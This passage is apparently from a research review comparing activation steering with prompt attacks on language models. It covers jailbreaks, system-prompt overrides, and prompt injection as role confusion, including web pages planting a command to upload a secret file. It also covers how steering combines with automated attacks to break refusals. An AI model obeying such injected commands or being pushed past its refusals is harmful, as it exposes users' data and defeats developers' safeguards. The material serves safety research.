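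Steering could also damage behaviours related to the one it targets. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, point out that few studies check whether steering alters only the intended property, and that such behaviours have received especially little attention. For the chatbot, these would include writing acronyms, headings and computer code in which capitals have a meaning.

Prompt-only vectors can be less effective on long prompts. On mathematics prompts of about 1,000 tokens, which included five worked examples, the prompt-only vector added its concept less successfully than the full-sequence vector on Gemma-2-9B (0.489 against 0.640) but more successfully on Qwen2.5-32B (1.036 against 0.749). The attacking requests in the other test averaged only 53 to 61 tokens. On a smaller model, a user might be able to weaken a four-token edit by writing a very long message. The many-shot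 attack would be a natural test of this, but Bao and colleagues did not try it.

### Stronger attacks and newer models

In both studies a language model wrote the override or suppression requests without feedback from the defended model. Neither study tested an attacker who keeps rewriting a message until it works, or one who has the vector and optimises text against it, though some of the run-time defences described earlier have faced such attackers. An ordinary override reduced the steered score on Gemma-3-27B by 24%, so a better one would presumably reduce it more. A company would mainly need to know how much more before replacing a system prompt with a vector.

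The tested models, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, are also at least a generation behind current open-weight models, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. Newer models such as Gemma 4 31B often follow the instruction hierarchy much better. Wu and colleagues found that larger models are easier to prompt into breaking a rule, but this may not hold for models trained to resist such prompts. If it doesn't, system prompts would be a much stronger alternative to steering.

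No one seems to have published a replication of the suppression test, but Bao and colleagues repeated one of the RePS results for adding concepts, on Gemma-2-9B. The original score was 0.892. Theirs averaged 0.877 over ten random splits of the test requests, with individual scores from 0.831 to 0.906. Chance can therefore move such a score by several hundredths, and probably by more in a test with only 20 rules. Under attack, the gap between the best steering score and the prepended prompt's score was 0.459 on Gemma-3-27B but only 0.034 on Gemma-2-2B, where it could be due to chance.

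## Whether internal edits and prompt attacks act alike inside the model

A steering vector and a hostile message may both get a chatbot to write in capitals when its system prompt forbids it. If both weaken the same internal representation of the rule, a developer could use steering to estimate how the model would respond to hostile messages nobody has tried. If they work in different ways, a model could resist one but not the other, so the developer would have to test both.

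Steering tests could be useful even if internal edits and prompt attacks never produce identical activations. It might be enough that both push activations in a similar direction, or that models vulnerable to one tend to be vulnerable to the other. Most of the evidence is again about refusal.

### Steered states that no prompt reproduces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost certainly no prompt can give a model exactly the activations that steering gives it. The function that turns prompts into activations is non-surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in the activation space.

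The proof starts from the fact that there are too few prompts to fill the space. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so someone could in principle list every prompt, but no such list could cover a space of real numbers. If you add a random vector to a point that one prompt reaches, the result therefore has zero probability of being exactly a point that another prompt reaches, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a ratio of two whole numbers.

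Real steering vectors are not random, since researchers usually compute them from the model's own activations. To cover difference-in-means vectors, Mishra and colleagues take any two different prompts, A and B, and define

g(Θ) = ‖h_B(Θ) − (h_A(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²,

where Θ stands for the model's weights, v for the steering vector, and h_A and h_B for the activations on the two prompts. The function g is zero only if steering on prompt A gives the same activation as prompt B without steering. It is also analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have no chance of falling in it. The researchers therefore need only one set of weights for which g is not zero, and they construct one by hand. They also prove that a vector designed to force a match at one token almost certainly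 fails to match at the next.

The proof assumes that the network uses smooth functions, that its weights start out random and go through finitely many training steps, and that the prompts used to compute the vector vary in length and wording. It also treats activations as exact real numbers, although computers round them.

The theorem has limited consequences for safety. It applies to random vectors of any length, so even a vector too short to change a single word of the output would take the model to a state that no prompt produces. The proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never give the same activations. "Write in capitals, please" and "Please write in capitals" therefore put the model in different states too, though it may well give the same reply to both. For a steering test, it matters whether a prompt can get close enough to the steered state to have the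 same effect, but Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Shih and colleagues found that effective steering vectors are much longer than natural changes in activations, which is better evidence that steered states are far from ordinary ones.

### The search for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts on three small models with up to about a billion parameters. One method, SipIt, reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one matches, then moving to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token for all the steered ones. This failure is not very informative, because the first position has only one natural state for each token in the vocabulary, and a steered activation was very unlikely to match one of them.

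The researchers then tried many-shot jailbreaking with up to 64 examples. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. They conclude that steering and jailbreaking break refusal by different means.

Distance may be the wrong measure, however, because it includes differences between activations that have nothing to do with refusal. Suppose the first coordinate represents refusal and the second everything else. Steering changes (3,1) to (0,1), a distance of 3. A long prompt might also remove refusal but change much else, giving (0,6), which is 5 away from the steered state. The prompt has moved the activation farther from the steered state, even though both methods reduced refusal by the same amount. Measuring only the component along the refusal direction would have tested the claim better.

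In another trial, the model copied a steered reply word for word when told to, but its activations differed from the steered ones. The same text can therefore come from different internal states, so the theorem cannot rule out a prompt that has the same effect on the output as steering.

Mishra and colleagues' comparison of attacks is more relevant to developers. They tried a simple text attack and a steering attack on seven models, and detected refusals by looking for stock phrases. On six of the models, the text attack succeeded 77% to nearly 100% of the time, and steering succeeded at least 98% of the time. The seventh was a version of Llama-3-8B trained to withstand disturbances to its activations. The text attack never succeeded on it, but steering succeeded 91% of the time. The steering result would therefore have misled a tester who used it to predict whether this text attack would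 work on that model.

The same result suggests that training a model to resist internal edits also gives it some protection against text attacks. The text attack succeeded 93% of the time on ordinary Llama-3-8B, so training against internal disturbances probably helped to block it. Coalson and Hong's models, which learned to refuse even with several refusal directions removed, also resisted prompt attacks well.

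### A shift that different jailbreaks share

If all jailbreaks changed activations in much the same way, a single internal edit could stand in for many of them. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) looked for such a shared change, using data on 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between a model's activations on the same requests with and without the jailbreak.

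In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different types of jailbreak had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66. Two control vectors were much less similar to them. One came from translating harmful requests into Italian, which did not stop the models from refusing, and the other represented happiness.

Ball and colleagues then took 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type and subtracted the vector of another jailbreak type while the model replied. The success rate, which started at 100% because only successful examples were used, fell substantially in all four models, and Qwen1.5 14B consistently refused again. Random vectors of the same length had much less effect. Even a vector computed from meaningless strings of characters worked against jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

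This transfer between types is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because an edit that strongly promotes refusal should work against any jailbreak, however the jailbreak works. Arditi and colleagues made a model refuse to discuss yoga by adding a refusal direction, but that doesn't show that the question about yoga had suppressed refusal. The similarity of the vectors is more direct evidence because it reflects what the jailbreaks did to the activations. But many of the jailbreaks surround the request with extra text, which neither control does, so some of the similarity may come from that text.

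In three of the four models, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from the same kind of contrast, so these prompt attacks and the refusal edit probably affect some of the same features. But removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors made them only slightly less similar to each other, and Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how far a jailbreak lowered the harmfulness signal and how often it succeeded. Steering against that signal would therefore reproduce only part of what the jailbreaks do.

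### Neutral instructions that weaken refusal

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that adding neutral instructions to harmful requests made models of several types and sizes refuse less often. In Qwen3-1.7B, the directions associated with refusal, harm and instructions partly overlapped. The neutral instructions also changed the geometry of refusal. A refusal vector computed without them could not restore refusal when they were present, but vectors related to the instructions, and not to refusal, could restore it.

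A steering vector can work in one prompt and fail in another, which is a problem for steering tests. A deployed chatbot usually has a system prompt with many neutral instructions about format and tone. If the tester computes the refusal vector from requests without such a prompt, the result may not apply to that chatbot.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a similar effect on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It measured refusal as the probability that the reply began with "I", as in "I can't help". Telling the model to answer with only a letter reduced this probability from about 0.5 to 0.05, whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. Assigning the model a role did not have this effect. An instruction to reply with one of four letters would lower the probability of "I" in any case, so the drop does not show that the model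 judged the questions to be less harmful. The paper makes its claim about the internal cause only for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Text that passes for a trusted source

Unlike refusal, which depends on the content of a request, an instruction hierarchy depends on who wrote the request. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) proposes that prompt injections work because models represent the source of a text mainly by how it sounds. Chat software tags each message as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. According to this account, a model can give a command in a web page a user's authority because it sounds like a user, even though it is tagged as a tool result.

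To test this, the researchers needed to measure which source the model represents a piece of text as coming from. They put passages of ordinary web text inside the tags of each of five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's reply and tool output. They then trained a linear probe to identify the role from the activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers call the probability it gives to the user role "Userness".

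The probes were applied to 200 real conversations in each of four open-weight models. When the users' messages were relabelled as tool output, the probes still assigned the user role an average probability (Userness) of 76% to 88%, and the probability of the tool role never rose above 20%. The models' activations therefore reflected the style of the text more than its tags.

Ye and colleagues next tested real injections by placing a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent was summarising. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which claimed that it came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success among framings that claimed the same source, so the result does not depend only on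 what the framings said.

Attacks that imitated a model's private reasoning showed the same pattern. Rewording the text to remove that style, while keeping its argument, cut their success rate from 61% to 10%.

This is good evidence that Userness predicts success, but changing the wording can affect more than the role. Ye and colleagues did not edit the role representation directly, and informal attempts to do so have had mixed results. Leong's steering along directions for a text's source had no effect, although the method failed its check on most of the models. Russinovich's CounterSteer changed how often agents followed planted instructions, but this does not show that it works by changing the role.

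The role probes also suggest why a system prompt might lose influence when it comes late in the input. Text later in the input scored lower on the system role, and adding system tags made no difference. This may be partly why appended system prompts performed poorly in Wu and colleagues' override tests, though the Gemma models they used have no separate system role.

### An outside check on newer models

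In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI tested role probes and four other internal signals on two 2026 models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless texts per model, and adapted the role probe to measure how much the injected text resembled a system message. The table shows how well each signal ranked injections above harmless texts, where a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

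| Signal | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to a system message | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention drawn from the trusted task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Probe trained to detect injections | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role signal was stronger for successful attacks than for failed ones, as the role-confusion account predicts, though on Gemma the difference was small. The signal from the probe trained to detect injections was stronger for failed attacks. An obvious injection may be easy both to detect and to resist, so a model can represent an attack clearly without following it.

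Attention was the signal that best separated successful attacks from harmless text. V-Steer, InstABoost and the gates from Shilov and colleagues all work through attention, so they may act on the same process that a successful injection exploits. However, Gupta and Tembey only measured the signals, and the successful attacks may also have differed from the failed ones in length or wording. Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 had failed until the researchers added text claiming authority. Only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen had been strengthened this way, and the difference in the role signal was larger there, so the added text probably does not explain that difference.

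### Combining an edit with a prompt attack

Two studies from February 2026 tested prompt attacks on steered models. The developer had steered each model for a legitimate purpose, and the attacker could only send text.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues steered three older chat models in two ways. One vector, computed from harmless requests paired with compliant and refusing openings, made the models more willing to help. The other, which used Stolfo and colleagues' method for formatting instructions, made replies more likely to be in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked as intended; for example, the compliance vector cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%.

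They then sent each model 400 harmful requests, first as written and then through an automated attack that rewrites each request based on the model's replies. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model and test | Unsteered | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain requests | 0.0% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, plain requests | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.5% |
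| Gemma-7B, plain requests | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, automated attack | 77.0% | 88.8% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, automated attack | 71.0% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-7B, automated attack | 71.0% | 90.2% | 93.5% |

The paper describes steering as a "force multiplier" for attacks, and the figures make it possible to check this. Suppose the compliance vector and the automated attack each broke refusal on their own and did so independently. The combined rate on Llama-2 would then be

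1 − (1 − 0.77)(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.81.

The observed rate was 94%. On Gemma, the same calculation gives 78%, but the observed rate was also 94%. On Llama-3, it gives 82%, close to the observed 81%. So in two of the three models, some requests apparently got a harmful answer only when steering and the attack were combined.

A shared threshold would explain this. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal harmfulness score exceeds 5, and a request scores 8. If steering and the attack each lower the score by 2, the model still refuses under either one alone, when the score is 6, but complies under both, when it is 4. Alternatively, the automated attack may have found better wordings by adapting to the steered model's replies.

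Xiong and colleagues found that steering had the largest effect on the probabilities of a reply's first few words, which often determine whether the model refuses. This would help explain why a vector for JSON can weaken refusal, since a reply that opens with a bracket does not open with the usual apology. A neutral formatting instruction in the prompt and a vector computed from such instructions can both reduce refusal, although the studies used different models and did not compare the two directly.

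Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods and included examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the edits would preserve proper refusals. They tested the models on harmful requests, both plain and combined with 25 jailbreaks. Each range in the table covers the five methods.

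| Model | Safe on plain requests, unsteered | Steered | Safe under jailbreaks, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 87–98% | 55% | 25–36% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88% | 85–93% | 60% | 42–55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 87–96% | 92% | 77–84% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | 96% | 60% | 44–50% |

Most of these edits would have seemed safe to a developer who tested only plain requests. One method removes any component of the steering vector along the direction for proper refusals, but it still lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety under jailbreaks by 25 percentage points.

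Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks make a model represent harmful requests as if they were harmless. In a two-dimensional projection of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. An edit that makes the model more compliant with requests near the harmless ones would therefore also affect jailbroken requests. This would explain why preserving refusal of plain harmful requests does not protect a model against jailbreaks. However, the projection covers only one layer of one model.

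Both studies suggest that steering and prompts affect overlapping parts of the computation behind refusal. They do not show that models that are easy to steer are also easy to attack with prompts when unsteered.

### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

Che and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a larger set of models. They made 64 models from Llama-3-8B by applying eight unlearning methods and saving the model at eight stages of each, then added one published model. They used five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering on all 65, and compared how much hazardous biology knowledge each attack recovered.

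Several kinds of tampering, including optimised changes to the activations, tended to work better on the models where prompt attacks worked better. Fine-tuning on relevant data was more useful as a cautious estimate of how well prompt attacks could work. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or exceeded the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It matched or exceeded a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the researchers making the predictions had not seen, on 60 of the models.

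The researchers also used the results of some attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack on each model. With four predictors, predicted and actual results correlated at 0.77 when they used only prompt attacks and at 0.83 when they could include tampering. The squares of these correlations show that the predictors explained about 59% and 69% of the variation. Tampering therefore added some information, but prompt attacks alone provided most of the predictive power. The prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, more strongly than tampering generally correlated with them.

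The evidence is weaker for editing activations in particular. The correlations were lower for the Institute's private attack, and the two methods that Che and colleagues single out as still predictive, harmless fine-tuning and pruning (deleting some of a model's weights), are not steering. The 65 models also all derive from one model, and many are successive stages of the same training run, so they are less varied than 65 separately trained models would be.

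Che and colleagues repeated the study with nine versions of Llama-3-8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to be more successful than prompt attacks. The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of the main set of prompt attacks, though a moderate correlation would be hard to detect with nine models. Tampering success did correlate well with the success of a private attack that unfolds over several messages.

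The success of tampering attacks can predict the success of prompt attacks even if the two work through different mechanisms. If some training methods suppress knowledge only weakly, fine-tuning and prompts may both recover it, in different ways. The prediction could fail when a developer trains a model against only one kind of attack, as with the version of Llama-3-8B that resisted text attacks but not steering.

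None of these models provides a test of obedience to a system prompt. McCauley and colleagues' benchmark would be a good starting point because it already covers many open-weight models. Researchers could measure how large an edit each model needs before it breaks a rule to write in lowercase, then check whether the models that needed the largest edits also resisted users best.
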